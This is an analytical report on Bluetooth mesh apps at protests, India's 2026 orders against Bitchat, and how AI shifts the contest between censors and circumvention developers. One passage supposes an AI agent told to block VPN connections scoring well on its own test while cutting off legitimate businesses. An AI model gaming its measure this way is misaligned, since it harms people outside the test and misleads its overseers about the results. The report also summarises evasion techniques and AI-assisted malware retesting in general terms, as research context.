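Most claims about mesh apps at protests rest on download counts. Everill reports rapid uptake of Bitchat in Uganda before the election of 15 January 2026 and in Iran during protests the same month, and says people also used it during Nepal's protests in September 2025. News reports described a similar surge in Madagascar later that month. These reports don't show how many people sent a message over Bluetooth, or how many of those messages arrived. Nepal had banned platforms without shutting down the whole internet, so people there may have used Bitchat's online mode or installed it as a precaution.

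The best evidence of use comes from Delhi. On 23 July 2026 the Indian government suspended mobile internet within 1.5 kilometres of Jantar Mantar, where students were protesting over exam irregularities. For *Cost of Access*, Azim (2026) interviewed protesters who had turned to Bitchat, Bridgefy and Briar. Neha Mukherjee, a Delhi University student, described exchanging short messages about where friends were, which side the police were on and where to charge a phone. Arnab, an engineering student who took part in Delhi and in a similar protest in Kolkata, said people had installed the app in advance and sent photographs and short voice notes across several hops. Arnab also said the mesh became truly useful only when enough people nearby were running the app. *CJP Protests* (Ullekh NP, 2026), in the magazine Open, also reported mesh messaging at the site.

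The interviews are good evidence that the apps worked for some people in a real crowd, but Azim quotes only four protesters. The download figures suggest much wider interest. The analytics firm Appfigures counted 65,462 Bitchat downloads in India in the 30 days to 24 July, all but 27 in the last week. But that figure covers the whole country and includes people who were just curious after seeing the news. Wi-Fi still worked near the protest, so Delhi wasn't a test of a complete blackout.

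RSF says protesters widely used mesh apps in Hong Kong, but Albrecht and colleagues noted in a presentation that Bridgefy's adoption was unclear. No published study seems to have measured the share of messages a mesh delivered during a real protest. Measuring this would be awkward because an app that recorded who received what would endanger its users. Developers could instead test delivery at a festival, with volunteers who agree to be tracked.

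Since the Delhi protest, Bitchat has disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in India after a government order, according to Downes (2026), in *bitchat*.

### What machine learning could do to a mesh

None of the published attacks on Bridgefy and Bitchat described here required machine learning, and police could jam Bluetooth around a square without it. A trained model would be more useful for identifying people or misleading them while the network stayed up.

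Police could try to recognise phones by their radio signals. Tiny manufacturing flaws make each Bluetooth chip transmit slightly differently, and software can learn to recognise a chip by these flaws even if the phone changes its Bluetooth address or the app changes its identifiers. University researchers have shown this in the laboratory and with strangers' phones in public places. The method isn't fully reliable, because temperature affects the signal and phones with the same kind of chip can be hard to tell apart. There is no public evidence that police have used it on a protest mesh. Chip makers could hide the flaws by adding small random variations to the signal. Protesters can also turn off Bluetooth before they go home, so that a receiver near their house can't match their phone to one at the protest.

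Working out who talks to whom is a more immediate concern. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that authorities can monitor which devices communicate, and when, even if they can't read the messages. Everill adds that this information is often enough to identify organisers. Albrecht and colleagues showed that an attacker could map Bridgefy users' contacts by exploiting flaws in the app, without a trained model. Nobody appears to have demonstrated a machine-learning version of this attack against a current mesh app, in the laboratory or at a protest.

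Flooding helps hide a message's recipient, because the message goes to everyone. Its author is easier to find, since the first transmission comes from the author's phone. Over several hours, a model might also detect that one phone regularly transmits shortly after another. The standard defence is for every phone to send at fixed intervals, using dummy messages when its owner has nothing to send. Perry and colleagues designed their system this way. With 1,000 phones each sending one message a minute, that means a million transmissions a minute even when nobody is talking. Inyangson and colleagues left this defence out of Amigo because their simulated networks were already congested without dummy messages.

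AI could also help an attacker find flaws in the app itself. Language models already find serious vulnerabilities in other software, and Bitchat's code is public. But there is no known case of an attacker using AI to find a flaw in a mesh app and exploit it at a protest. Developers can run the same tools on their own code first and pay for outside reviews. Getting repairs to users is difficult during a shutdown because their phones can't download updates. Apps could pass updates from phone to phone, provided each phone checks the developer's digital signature before installing them.

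Without that check, a shutdown makes it easier to spread fake apps. Ziya Sadr, a former political prisoner in Iran, has warned of fake download links and of paid influencers promoting compromised versions of protest apps, neither of which requires AI.

A censor's easiest use of a language model would be to fill an open channel with convincing lies. A model can write hundreds of messages in local slang, each from a different invented person, saying that the police have left one street or that an ambulance is waiting in another. A phone or laptop in the crowd could then send them. There is no documented case of this on a protest mesh. During an internet shutdown, people can't check such rumours against news sites or official accounts.

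Sending large numbers of false messages could do damage even if nobody believed them. In the crowd of 1,000 phones, one device sending 1,000 messages a minute would double the traffic and push genuine warnings out of phones' buffers sooner. An app can limit how many messages it relays for each sender, but if it doesn't require accounts, a sender can get around the limit by creating new identities.

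Some research systems rank messages by trust. Rangzen reserves more buffer space for messages from people who share friends with the phone's owner. Anix lets users vote messages up or down and recognise people they trust even when those people change pseudonyms. A message may take almost a day to reach 90% of Anix's network. Neither system has been shown to stop AI-written rumours at a protest, and a voting system can fail if an attacker creates enough fake voters.

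Hong Kong protesters vetted people offline, often over a long period, before adding them to a group. Members of a private group with authenticated messages can ignore the public channel. Someone who installed the app that morning has no such group. They can only give more weight to eyewitness messages that state a time and place and, if possible, walk over to check.

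## India's order to remove offline messaging apps in July 2026

In July 2026, the Indian government pressured Google, Apple and Microsoft while protesters in Delhi were using Bluetooth mesh apps to get around a shutdown. A Bluetooth mesh has no operator, but most people get their mesh app from Google or Apple, and the developers of Bitchat, one such app, keep its code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

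### The protests at Jantar Mantar

In May 2026 the authorities cancelled India's medical school entrance exam after someone leaked the questions. The Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical youth movement named after remarks by India's chief justice about unemployed young people, took up the students' cause, according to the Association for Progressive Communications' *From the internet to the streets* (2026). In June the government temporarily banned Telegram ahead of the repeat exam, and the company challenged the ban in court (Jha, *Telegram moves Delhi High Court against government ban before NEET -UG re-exam*, 2026).

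Thousands of students camped at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in central Delhi, and called for the education minister to resign. From 17 July the home ministry suspended mobile internet around the site about five times, according to *The blocking of BitChat's code on GitHub is unconstitutional and authoritarian* (2026), a statement by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. The order of 23 July was meant to last from 9:30 to 16:00, but the ministry extended it four times, to midnight on 25 July, according to the Internet Society (2026). The extensions lengthened the ordered shutdown from six and a half hours to about two and a half days. A tea seller nearby complained of losing business because customers couldn't pay by phone.

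### Three notices in one night

Late on 23 July the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), part of the home ministry, sent notices to Google, Apple and GitHub, giving each three hours to comply. The fullest account is *The Indian govt's crackdown on Bluetooth-enabled messaging apps that wasn't*, a Tech Trace newsletter article by a reporter who saw the documents.

| Recipient | What the notice named | What happened in July |
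|---|---|---|
| Google | Bitchat, Briar and Bridgefy | All three were still on the Play Store on 29 July |
| Apple | Bitchat and Bridgefy (Briar has no iPhone version) | Both were still on the App Store on 27 July |
| GitHub | Three Bitchat pages: the main project, the Android version and the Android downloads | GitHub removed nothing |

The notice to GitHub went out at 11:16 pm, and the deadline was three hours later, at 2:16 am. Jack Dorsey, Bitchat's creator, posted the notice on X the next day. The government hadn't published any of the notices, and the ones to Google and Apple became known only because reporters saw them.

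Dorsey had a copy because GitHub notifies users affected by a government request and lets them appeal. Before notifying them, GitHub requires the request to come from an official agency, identify the illegal content and cite the law or court order that makes it illegal. If it removes something, it publishes the request and tries to limit the removal to the country concerned. GitHub told The Tech Trace that Bitchat's case was still at the notification stage and that "no take down has been done so far." Its public record lists only one removal at the request of an Indian agency, that of a page of election projections in Tamil Nadu in April 2026.

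The apps stayed in Google's and Apple's stores, which the appeal process doesn't explain. A technology executive told The Tech Trace that on 24 July, less than a day after the notices, the government told the companies not to remove the apps. A telecom executive said mobile operators had also received instructions to block the apps or their web addresses, and then to unblock them. Both spoke anonymously, and the newsletter couldn't establish which agency had instructed the operators or why the government had changed its mind.

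The notices are well documented. Outlook Business reports that another news site, Moneycontrol, also reviewed the order to Google. The evidence for the reversal comes from one unnamed executive in each industry, but it fits how Google and Apple acted. They left the apps up for days after a three-hour deadline, with no known penalty, which would have been a surprising risk without some reassurance. GitHub didn't answer when asked whether officials had told it to leave the code alone, so it is unclear whether its appeal process would have withstood real pressure.

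The minister resigned on 25 July, and the organisers called off the protest after 36 days.

### The government's case

I4C's notices made three complaints about the apps. They have no central server through which police can intercept messages. Users don't register or give a phone number, so police can't ask a company who sent a message. And people can keep messaging each other when the authorities have lawfully cut the network. The notices cited "intelligence inputs" that such apps could help people organise violent protests, spread misinformation or plan crimes.

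The description of the technology is broadly accurate, and the second complaint is probably the strongest. If someone used a mesh to direct a mob towards a house, investigators would have no subscriber records to request. The interception complaint is weaker for Bitchat's public channels, which an officer in the crowd could read with the app.

The third complaint is harder to reconcile with the shutdown order, which suspended mobile internet services. Bluetooth messages don't use those services, so sending them arguably didn't breach the order. I4C also cited a provision of the Information Technology Act on compensation for damage to computer systems. The Tech Trace's reporter could see how it applied only by reading one clause very broadly, as covering help with unauthorised access to a network.

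The Internet Freedom Foundation objected that the notice to GitHub didn't identify any unlawful messages. The notice relied on what the app was "capable of" enabling, and the group argued that the same reasoning would let the state seal a telephone exchange. It also said that a three-hour deadline set close to midnight was disproportionate and left no time for legal advice. Most importantly, it argued that I4C had used the wrong law.

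### Two sections of one law

India's Information Technology Act of 2000 lets the government block online content and, separately, sets conditions under which companies are not liable for what their users post. Its definition of an intermediary, quoted by Amnesty International (2026), covers anyone who stores or transmits a record for another person. The definition lists telecom operators and web hosts, and its general wording is broad enough to include app stores.

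| | Section 69A | Section 79(3)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Lets the government block public access to content | Ends a company's protection from liability if it leaves unlawful material up after official notice |
| Safeguards | A hearing, written reasons and a review committee | No hearing or review committee |
| Use against Bitchat | By the IT ministry, October 2026 | By I4C, July 2026 |

Section 79's safe harbour normally protects a company such as GitHub from liability for users' uploads. A notice under Section 79(3)(b) puts that protection at risk. Formally, the company can refuse, but it may then have to defend itself in court over somebody else's content. The notice to GitHub also threatened criminal prosecution. For a large company with staff in India, removing one app is much safer than refusing.

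In *BitChat-Github Takedown Shows India Redrawing Its Perimeter of Online Control*, Sinha (2026) argues that the government chose this route to avoid the procedure that Section 69A requires. The legal group SFLC.in says that Section 79(3)(b) gives no power to block anything. Both rely on *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, a 2015 judgment in which the Supreme Court upheld Section 69A because of its safeguards. The Internet Freedom Foundation adds that the judgment also narrowed Section 79(3)(b), so companies need to act only on a court order or on a government notification limited to the constitutional grounds for restricting speech.

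The government reads its powers more widely, and the courts haven't settled the matter. In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to the system agencies use to send these notices. Other challenges were pending when I4C wrote to GitHub.

### How much the safeguards are worth

Briar's developers had already gone to court over Section 69A. In April 2023 I4C asked the IT ministry to block 14 apps in Jammu and Kashmir, including Briar, saying that terrorists and their supporters used them, and the ministry blocked them in May. This was the first known use of Section 69A to block something in only one region, according to CyberPeace's *When Bluetooth Became a Battleground*.

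Briar challenged an earlier order in the Delhi High Court and lost in July 2024. The Tech Trace reports that Justice Subramonium Prasad held that the principles of natural justice, which include the right to a fair hearing, "can be given a go-by" in matters of national security. The July 2026 notices cited the defence of India and the security of the state, so a court might have used the same reasoning to reject a demand for a hearing even if I4C had used the proper section of the law.

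The ministry has also used Section 69A on a scale that leaves little room for individual hearings. News reports in January 2025 described the removal of VPN apps from Indian app stores. *What India's 3,000-App Ban Reveals About Digital Censorship Under Section 69A* (Bansal, 2025) reports that three orders under Section 69A between 29 April and 15 May that year told Google to remove more than 3,000 apps, an average of more than 1,000 per order.

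### The removal in October

The July reprieve lasted about ten weeks. On 3 October Dorsey posted a notice in which Apple said it would remove Bitchat from the Indian App Store at the IT ministry's demand. *Apple pulls offline messaging app Bitchat from India store* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that the government had used Section 69A this time. Three days later, *India orders removal of Jack Dorsey's Bitchat app from stores* (Senjo, 2026) reported that the app had also disappeared from Google's Play Store.

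By then, the Cockroach Janta Party had begun a nationwide campaign for the resignation of the Chief Election Commissioner. According to The Hitavada's *Bitchat's removal* (2026), unnamed government sources told reporters that Bitchat was a law-and-order concern because anyone could turn on Bluetooth and send messages that hop across several phones. Bridgefy also relays messages between phones, but the reports name only Bitchat, and it is unclear whether the ministry acted against Bridgefy or Briar as well.

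The change of legal basis formally addresses the Internet Freedom Foundation's first objection, but it doesn't show that the ministry followed the procedure. In its notice, Apple told Dorsey only that the app included illegal content and that he should ask the ministry for details, which suggests that the ministry hadn't sent its reasons to the developer.

### Distribution instead of detection

There is no sign that the Indian authorities tried to detect mesh traffic, with or without machine learning. Bluetooth messages don't pass through the DPI equipment in an operator's network, so a traffic classifier there would have nothing to examine. To detect the messages, police would have needed radio receivers around the square. The Internet Freedom Foundation cites reports of signal jammers at the site, but some protesters still exchanged messages over Bluetooth, so any jammers either didn't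 block Bluetooth's frequencies or didn't cover the whole crowd.

A notice to an app store costs almost nothing compared with Roskomnadzor's filter. The state doesn't have to work out which phones are running the app, and a developer can't defeat the order by changing packet sizes. Sinha sees the order as a continuation of the government's old habits. Once messages no longer passed through the telecom operators, the government looked for another company it could pressure.

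Removing an app from a national store causes collateral damage across the whole country, whereas the July shutdown affected a circle three kilometres across. The removal affects even people who want the app for a trek or a flood, and it lasts until somebody reverses it.

### Would a removal in July have worked?

Nobody complied with the July notices, so the defences against them were never tested. Bitchat stayed available because Google, Apple and GitHub left it up, though Bitcoin Magazine, which is sympathetic to the project, announced in *Bitchat Mesh App Defies India Cybercrime Notice After Protesters Use It* (2026) that Bitchat had won. The effect of an actual removal would have depended on three ways around it.

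Copies of Bitchat that were already installed would have kept working, and many people had the app. Bitcoin Magazine cites an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower of more than 91,000 Indian downloads in five days of the week that ended on 23 July. Appfigures' count is lower, at about 65,000, but on either estimate tens of thousands of phones had Bitchat before GitHub's deadline passed. Neither estimate shows how many of those phones were at Jantar Mantar.

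CyberPeace calls the July order largely symbolic for this reason, but that seems to overestimate the app's resilience. A mesh improves as more people nearby join it, and a protest that lasts for weeks keeps attracting newcomers. They would have struggled to install anything inside the shutdown zone anyway, so a removal would have most affected people preparing at home. It would also have stopped existing users from getting security fixes through the store, which matters because Bitchat has a record of flaws.

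**Copies of the code.** After the notice became public, developers copied the code to other sites, including Radicle, a decentralised code-sharing network. OSTechNix counted more than 3,600 forks (copies of the project under other users' accounts) on GitHub itself, though some must predate the notice. I4C's notice listed three specific addresses, so it didn't cover the forks, but a second notice could have. Copies on Radicle would be much harder to remove.

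Mirrors are better at preserving the project than at getting the app to a crowd. Most protesters can't use source code until someone builds it into an installable app. A mirror can also host the finished Android file, but users then have to find it and decide whether to trust it. Publicity from the notice may have helped more than the mirrors did, because it introduced Bitchat to people who had never heard of it.

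Bitchat's Android version can send its own installation file to a nearby phone over Wi-Fi or Nearby Share, with no internet connection. If every phone with the app passed it to one new phone every ten minutes, ten copies would become 1,280 in 70 minutes. Real sharing would be slower, because people have to find each other, agree to install a file from outside the app store and click through Android's warnings. There are no published figures on how many people in Delhi got the app this way.

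iPhone users had no such option. When Apple removed Bitchat from its Chinese store earlier in 2026, new users there were left with no way to install it, according to Gadget Hacks (2026). In India, Apple's October notice also closed TestFlight, its channel for trial versions of apps, as Prokerala's *Apple removes 'Bitchat' from 'India App Store' after MeitY order* (2026) reported.

A removal on the night of 23 July would therefore have come too late to silence the camp. It would have shut out new iPhone users and made installation harder for everyone else, but most Indian phones run Android, and a determined group could have passed the app from phone to phone. The October removal was better timed for the government because it came near the start of a nationwide campaign, when people outside Delhi had had less reason to install the app. No figures on Bitchat's use in India since then appear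 to be public.

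## Which side gains from more capable AI

Censors and tool makers can be compared by what military theorists call the offense-defense balance, which here means what a censor must spend to deny a given share of protesters a usable channel, relative to what tool makers must spend to restore it. A censor's costs include collateral damage as well as equipment and salaries. Iran's shutdown in spring 2026 cost its economy an estimated $40 million a day. India's government got Bitchat removed from two app stores for little more than the cost of writing to Apple and Google.

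Suppose a filter costs $25 million and cuts off nine in ten VPN users. If developers can reconnect them for $1 million, the balance is 25 to 1 in the developers' favour. If it takes $50 million, the balance is 2 to 1 in the censor's. The balance also depends on what share of users the developers aim to reconnect. Reconnecting one in a hundred is cheap and may be enough to get a video out of the country, but it won't help a crowd find an open street. *On Modeling the Costs of Censorship* (2014) uses similar reasoning to recommend that developers build tools that slow censors down and use up their resources, since censors typically adapt to any successful tool.

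### When both sides invest more

AI lets each engineer do more, which has much the same effect as both sides hiring more engineers. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how the balance changes as both sides invest more. One of their models concerns software flaws, which an attacker can exploit only if the defender hasn't found them too. A system has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one at random. If the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, then on average

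usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

In this contest, the tool maker is the attacker because it looks for gaps in the firewall, and the censor is the defender. The formula gives these results for a firewall with 100 gaps.

| Gaps each side finds | Gaps the tool maker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides put in more effort, the tool maker gains until each side has found half the gaps, and after that the censor gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. It appears if four conditions hold: the attacker can find weak spots when investment is low, a fully defended spot lets nothing through, the defender can eventually defend every spot, and the attack fails overall if it fails at every spot. They doubt that missile defence meets all four. A ship could hardly fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in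 one another's way, so more missiles on both sides would keep helping the attacker.

A censor who blocks only what the filter recognises also faces a growing number of gaps, because developers can open new servers and invent new protocols. An allowlist or a total shutdown stops that growth. If the model is roughly right, heavy investment favours the censor only where it is willing to block by default.

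Garfinkel and Dafoe also show that the defender gains when both sides tend to find the same flaws, and they suggest that automated tools could make this overlap more likely. If a developer and a censor ask the same AI model for ways through a firewall, the censor may close a gap before anyone uses it.

### The case that censors gain

Some developers of evasion tools think censors have had the upper hand for years. The developers of Geneva, a program that searches for ways past censors, said in a talk abstract published by the University of Maryland that researchers had to measure and understand a censor before they could devise a way around it. Better AI could add to the censors' lead in several ways.

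A national firewall can monitor every connection that crosses the border, while a tool maker can observe only its own users' traffic. *ML / statistical classifier*, a page in Lantern's index of published research, summarises a simulation in which a censor pools evidence about each server, much as Wails and colleagues proposed. Using classifiers that detected 90–99% of circumvention connections, the censor soon blocked practically all circumvention traffic. But Snowflake uses short-lived proxies, and more than 94% of its users still got a working one within two steps of the simulation.

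A complete view of the network also doesn't help much if tunnelled traffic has the same timing as ordinary browsing. The same page describes AEGIS, a detector that caught 99.5% of the unwanted traffic in its main test, but only 1.17% when a person was actively browsing through VLESS Reality, a tunnel that runs over TLS.

Censors can also label many examples, because they can install a VPN app and know that the connections it makes are VPN traffic. Geedge's engineers found the address of ProtonVPN's server list in the app's debugging log and collected about 5,800 server addresses from that list, according to Lantern (2026). After blocking those, they ran a script that reconnected repeatedly until it found about 200 more.

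Such lists are of limited use because a large provider can keep adding servers. According to an internal report from the MESA laboratory, also catalogued by Lantern (2026), collecting more than 10,000 Psiphon addresses delayed a test user's connection by at least three minutes. That is a small effect for so many addresses, although the collection later grew to about 70,000.

Any large state can now afford to use AI to read public posts, and Law, the former Hong Kong legislator, argues that this has strengthened Chinese censorship. But censors may not use the best tools available. Ablove and colleagues found that leading Chinese AI companies still filter their own chatbots with keywords. AI also doesn't help a state read end-to-end encrypted messages unless police get hold of a phone.

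Finally, a state can frighten many people by identifying a few. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents among the operations the AI company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. InterSecLab's account of Geedge's products offers similar evidence. Deterrence weakens as more people break the rule, and Psiphon had four million daily users in late January 2026, when Iranians had good reason to be afraid. Mistaken arrests can also turn bystanders against the government. Even so, disguising packets better does little to protect someone already identified through an informer or a seized phone.

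### The case that tool makers gain

A tool maker can fail in many ways as long as one route works. According to Lantern, Psiphon, which switches between several protocols, kept 1.5 million users connected at once during Iran's shutdown of June 2025. That was about a third of its usual Iranian audience. One surviving route may have limited capacity, and users have to find it. The idea that one route is enough holds best for sending evidence abroad and least well for coordinating a crowd.

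Developers can also distribute a fix to everyone with almost no extra work. Some fixes don't require users to update an app. Psiphon, for example, has used a program called packetman that changes how its servers open connections, so that a censor's equipment loses track of them. Lantern notes that users needn't know about the change.

Censors also see published fixes. Lantern's *Protocol mimicry* reports that in June 2024 the MESA laboratory compiled a survey of academic work on censorship and circumvention, which named Lantern, Psiphon and Signal among the tools that imitate browsers' TLS connections. Disguises produced by machine learning can be exposed in the same way. In *obfsgen*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model on 23.4 million connections from a university network to decide when a tunnel sends data and how much. A censor looking for known tunnels did little better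 than guessing, but one who had the model's weights (its trained internal values) could tell the traffic apart moderately well. If the weights come with an app that anyone can download, a censor can probably extract them.

The most popular tunnels hide in traffic the state needs. Wu, Du and colleagues explain that Trojan, VLESS and NaiveProxy all use TLS because blocking it outright would break too much else. A state can counter even better-disguised tunnels by relying less on the global internet. Hendrix (2026), in *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*, describes how Iran and Russia spent the year building domestic alternatives and used shutdowns to push people onto them. MESA's notes also record work on an allowlist filter.

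AI also speeds up programming. The Human Rights Foundation, a group that supports dissidents, says that a human rights defender with no coding experience can now build a circumvention tool or secure communications app in hours rather than months. That is plausible for a working prototype, but a tool that people can trust with their freedom also needs a security review, servers, fresh addresses and a way to reach users. Bitchat's early identity flaw shows the risk of an app spreading faster than reviewers can check it.

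### Automated search by tool makers

Geneva, published in 2019, uses a genetic algorithm to find ways to evade censorship. It combines four actions: dropping, altering, duplicating and splitting packets. The program tries each combination on a connection that a real censor is watching, keeps the ones that work best, then mixes and alters them for the next round.

A typical trick is to send a fake request to close the connection, with a time-to-live too short for it to reach the server. The censor's equipment detects the request and stops monitoring the connection. The server never receives it, so the connection stays open.

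In laboratory tests, Geneva rediscovered 30 of 36 published strategies. It also found a working strategy in 23 of 27 live sessions against China's firewall, each lasting four to eight hours, according to Lantern's summary of the paper. Later researchers took the method further:

- For *GET /out*, they searched for changes to an application's own messages, which are easier to build into apps. They found 77 strategies for HTTP and nine for the domain name system, across China, India and Kazakhstan.
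- For *Measuring and Evading Turkmenistan's Internet Censorship* (2023), they trained Geneva from machines outside the country and found five new strategies. All five worked every time.

These strategies get a request past a filter that looks for forbidden names. They don't change a proxy's long-term traffic pattern or reopen a blocked address, and they can themselves be conspicuous. When Ling and colleagues tested Geneva against three simulated censors, it evaded two. The third blocked it because of its duplicate and malformed packets.

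Developers of circumvention tools are starting to use language models. *CircumVolve* (2026), which Lantern recommends to its protocol designers, uses them to search for evasion strategies. *CensorAlert* (Zohaib, Sheffey and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to watch forums and chat groups for reports of new blocking, then translate and summarise those reports. Lantern also has an index of 543 papers, which coding agents such as Claude Code can use to look up the detection methods a planned protocol would face. There seem to be no published figures on how much sooner these tools get users back online.

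Automation can be useful without a machine learning model. *Towards Automated DNS Censorship Circumvention* (Lange, Niere and Somorovsky, 2026) describes a program that tries known ways around domain name blocking until one works. The program found working methods in China and Iran.

### Automated search by censors

The Geedge leak shows that censors are automating their work too. For Myanmar, scripts took VPN apps apart and intercepted their traffic to find server addresses, then connected repeatedly to collect more. Image-recognition software closed advertisements that would have stalled the scripts. According to Lantern (2026), Geedge's engineers logged 17,554 test connections and 4,073 servers for one app, SuperVPN, and reported a 24-hour blocking rate of 94%.

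Geedge also tested its rules before release. Lantern (2026) reports that in one case engineers tried a list of 1,881 server addresses and five domain names in two test environments and found no wrongful blocks. A separate program sent newly found Psiphon addresses to a live blocklist every hour, though Lantern does not say when it ran. By November 2024, the company had produced signatures for more than 1,400 apps, including games and banking apps, according to Lantern (2026).

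Most of this is ordinary scripting, and engineers still did much of the analysis by hand. The catalogue entries show no sign of a language model writing blocking rules. A trained model might be writing them in Roskomnadzor's new filter, if the agency uses the filter offline, as some Russian experts believe.

A case from espionage shows a more complete cycle of testing and revision. Anthropic describes a Russian hacking group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote and retested it until none did. Anthropic concludes that each new detection rule used to slow attackers down, but that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders.

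A circumvention developer could run the same loop on a blocked protocol, but would need a copy of the firewall to test against. Developers normally can't obtain a national firewall the way hackers can obtain commercial security products. The firewalls used by Geedge's customers are now an exception, because researchers have rebuilt the company's system from the leaked code.

### What each side can hand to AI now

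Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that held for screening posts, the $40 million a year needed to read 100 million posts a day would drop to about $3 million after a year. The saving would matter more to a small state, or to a volunteer project that wants an agent to analyse a new firewall's behaviour overnight, than to a rich state. Cheaper AI doesn't reduce the cost of carrying traffic through servers, which is a large part of the expense of running a free circumvention tool.

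METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. The tasks were mostly in software and had answers that a program could check. The length of task that models could complete was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Writing a signature to detect one VPN app's traffic and adding padding to break that signature are probably both within that range.

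How easily each side can check its results may matter more than how fast it can write code. A censor can download a VPN app and repeatedly test new rules against it, but a developer usually needs a connection inside the censored country, where a test can expose a server's address or endanger a volunteer. Lantern notes that even automated tools for finding server-side fixes have needed a user's machine under the researchers' control during training.

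Censors can't check for collateral damage as quickly as developers of circumvention tools can check whether a connection worked. A developer knows within seconds, but an exporter whose VPN stops working may take days to complain, if the complaint reaches the right office at all. An AI agent told to block as many VPN connections as possible could therefore score well on its own test while cutting off legitimate businesses. This matters much more to a cautious censor than to one who would shut down the whole network.

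### The next few years and the longer run

Tool makers will probably gain more at first in places where the government wants most of the internet to keep working. Most known censorship equipment still relies on fixed rules, and developers can change an app faster than a ministry can buy a new filter, as the one-day fix for China's 2021 detector showed. But even a few hours without an app matter during a protest, and a censor who times a block for one can cut people off before they download the fix.

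Over a longer period, both sides may get so good at shaping and classifying traffic that neither gains much advantage from it. The contest would then depend on addresses, app stores, phones and allowlists, where a state can use legal powers that developers don't have. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also favors the state if the state can limit the number of routes. The main constraint on the state is the economic damage that blocking causes, so a country with good domestic substitutes for foreign services can block more than one without them.

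Rich states such as China and Russia can afford to work on all of this at once, and other governments can buy the results. InterSecLab's report, as summarised by Lantern, argues that Geedge has turned a national firewall from a multi-year engineering programme into a purchase. InterSecLab also argues that customers benefit from MESA's continuing research. A signature written for Myanmar can be reused in Ethiopia at almost no extra cost.

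Buyers have to wait for the vendor, though. Geedge's engineers spent several weeks working to block iTOP VPN for the Ethiopian deployment. They found that a new rule affected only connections made after it arrived, so anyone already connected stayed online, according to Lantern (2026). Buyers also share the vendor's mistakes, so a developer who finds a gap in one country may be able to use it in several others.

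Coding agents could make buyers less dependent on the vendor by letting a small local team write its own rules. No such case is publicly known. A government that can't wait for new rules can still order its operators to cut the network, as Myanmar and Pakistan kept doing after they bought Geedge's equipment.

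## Commitments that companies and developers could make

A government that wants to stop protest messages often needs the cooperation of a company, such as one that runs an app store, a cloud service or a satellite network. These companies could promise in advance how they will respond to government demands. Promises are easy to publish, so each one is worth testing with four questions: which companies have made it, what it would prevent, whether it would survive a legal threat, and whether the government could replace the company.

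### Apple in Hong Kong, China and Russia

Apple at first rejected HKmap.live, an app on which people in Hong Kong marked where they had seen police, protesters, blocked roads or tear gas, but approved it in October 2019 after an internal review. Fortune (2019) reported that the app went straight to the top of the local download charts. Apple removed it a week later, after the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper criticised the company, according to MacRumors' *Tim Cook Defends Removal of Hong Kong Mapping App From App Store* (2019).

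Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, told staff that police had supplied "credible information" that people were using HKmap.live to target individual officers for violence. He also said the app broke Hong Kong law and Apple's guidelines, according to Fortune's *Apple's response to Hong Kong protests and Beijing's complaints overshadows macOS Catalina* (2019). The police may have been right, since a map that helps a bystander avoid tear gas can also help an attacker find an officer alone, but outsiders had only Cook's summary of the evidence. Removing the app also didn't fully block access, because iPhone owners could still open the browser version.

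In November 2022, Apple restricted AirDrop on iPhones in China. AirDrop sends files directly between nearby Apple devices, and protesters had used it to pass leaflets to strangers because the files never cross the Great Firewall. Users could previously accept files from everyone for as long as they liked. A software update cut this to ten minutes, after which the phone accepts files only from contacts, according to Daily Maverick's *Apple limits iPhone file-sharing tool used for protests in China* (2022). Protesters could then reach only strangers who had turned the setting on within the past ten minutes.

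When Apple limited AirDrop's "Everyone" setting to 10 minutes in China, it said it wanted to reduce unwanted file sharing. Daring Fireball's *‘Everyone’ AirDrop Is Now Limited to Just 10 Minutes for iPhone Users* (2022) objected that this didn't explain why the change applied only in China, and Quartz got no answer when it asked. Apple extended the limit to other countries in December, which fits its stated reason but doesn't explain why it started with China. No government order has come to light, so a promise to publish such orders would have missed this case. Apple would also have needed to promise to explain why it weakens any feature in one country first.

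Apple has removed far more apps in Russia. Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia’s internet regulator’s request in 2025* (2026) gives the yearly figures from the company's transparency reports.

| Year | Apps Apple removed in Russia at the authorities' request |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 |
| 2023 | 12 |
| 2024 | 171 |
| 2025 | 1,213 |

The 2025 figure is 59% of all apps Apple removed worldwide at governments' request that year. Vietnam came second with 335 and China third with 196. Apple doesn't name the apps. The Russian news outlet iStories believes most were VPNs, which is plausible because Roskomnadzor sent Google 801 demands to remove circumvention services that year.

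Apple cites the law as its reason in these cases. In July 2024 it told VPN developers that their apps included "content that is illegal in Russia", according to Tech.co's *Russia Accused of Forcing Apple to Remove VPNs from App Store*. In April 2026 it used the same words to the software company AdGuard and cited an article of Russia's information law, according to Tom's Guide's *AdGuard's TrustTunnel iOS client pulled from Russian App Store*. The demands extend beyond VPNs. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Apple removes US-funded news app from its Russia store* (2024) describes the removal of a Russian-language news app run by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty.

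### Notice, publication and delay

Roskomnadzor announced 25 of the VPN removals in 2024. The censorship monitor GreatFire found that nearly 60 more VPN apps had disappeared from Apple's Russian App Store by mid-September, for a total of 98, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple removes nearly 60 additional VPNs from its Russian App Store* (2024). Some developers may have withdrawn their own apps, but outsiders can't tell because Apple publishes totals without naming the apps.

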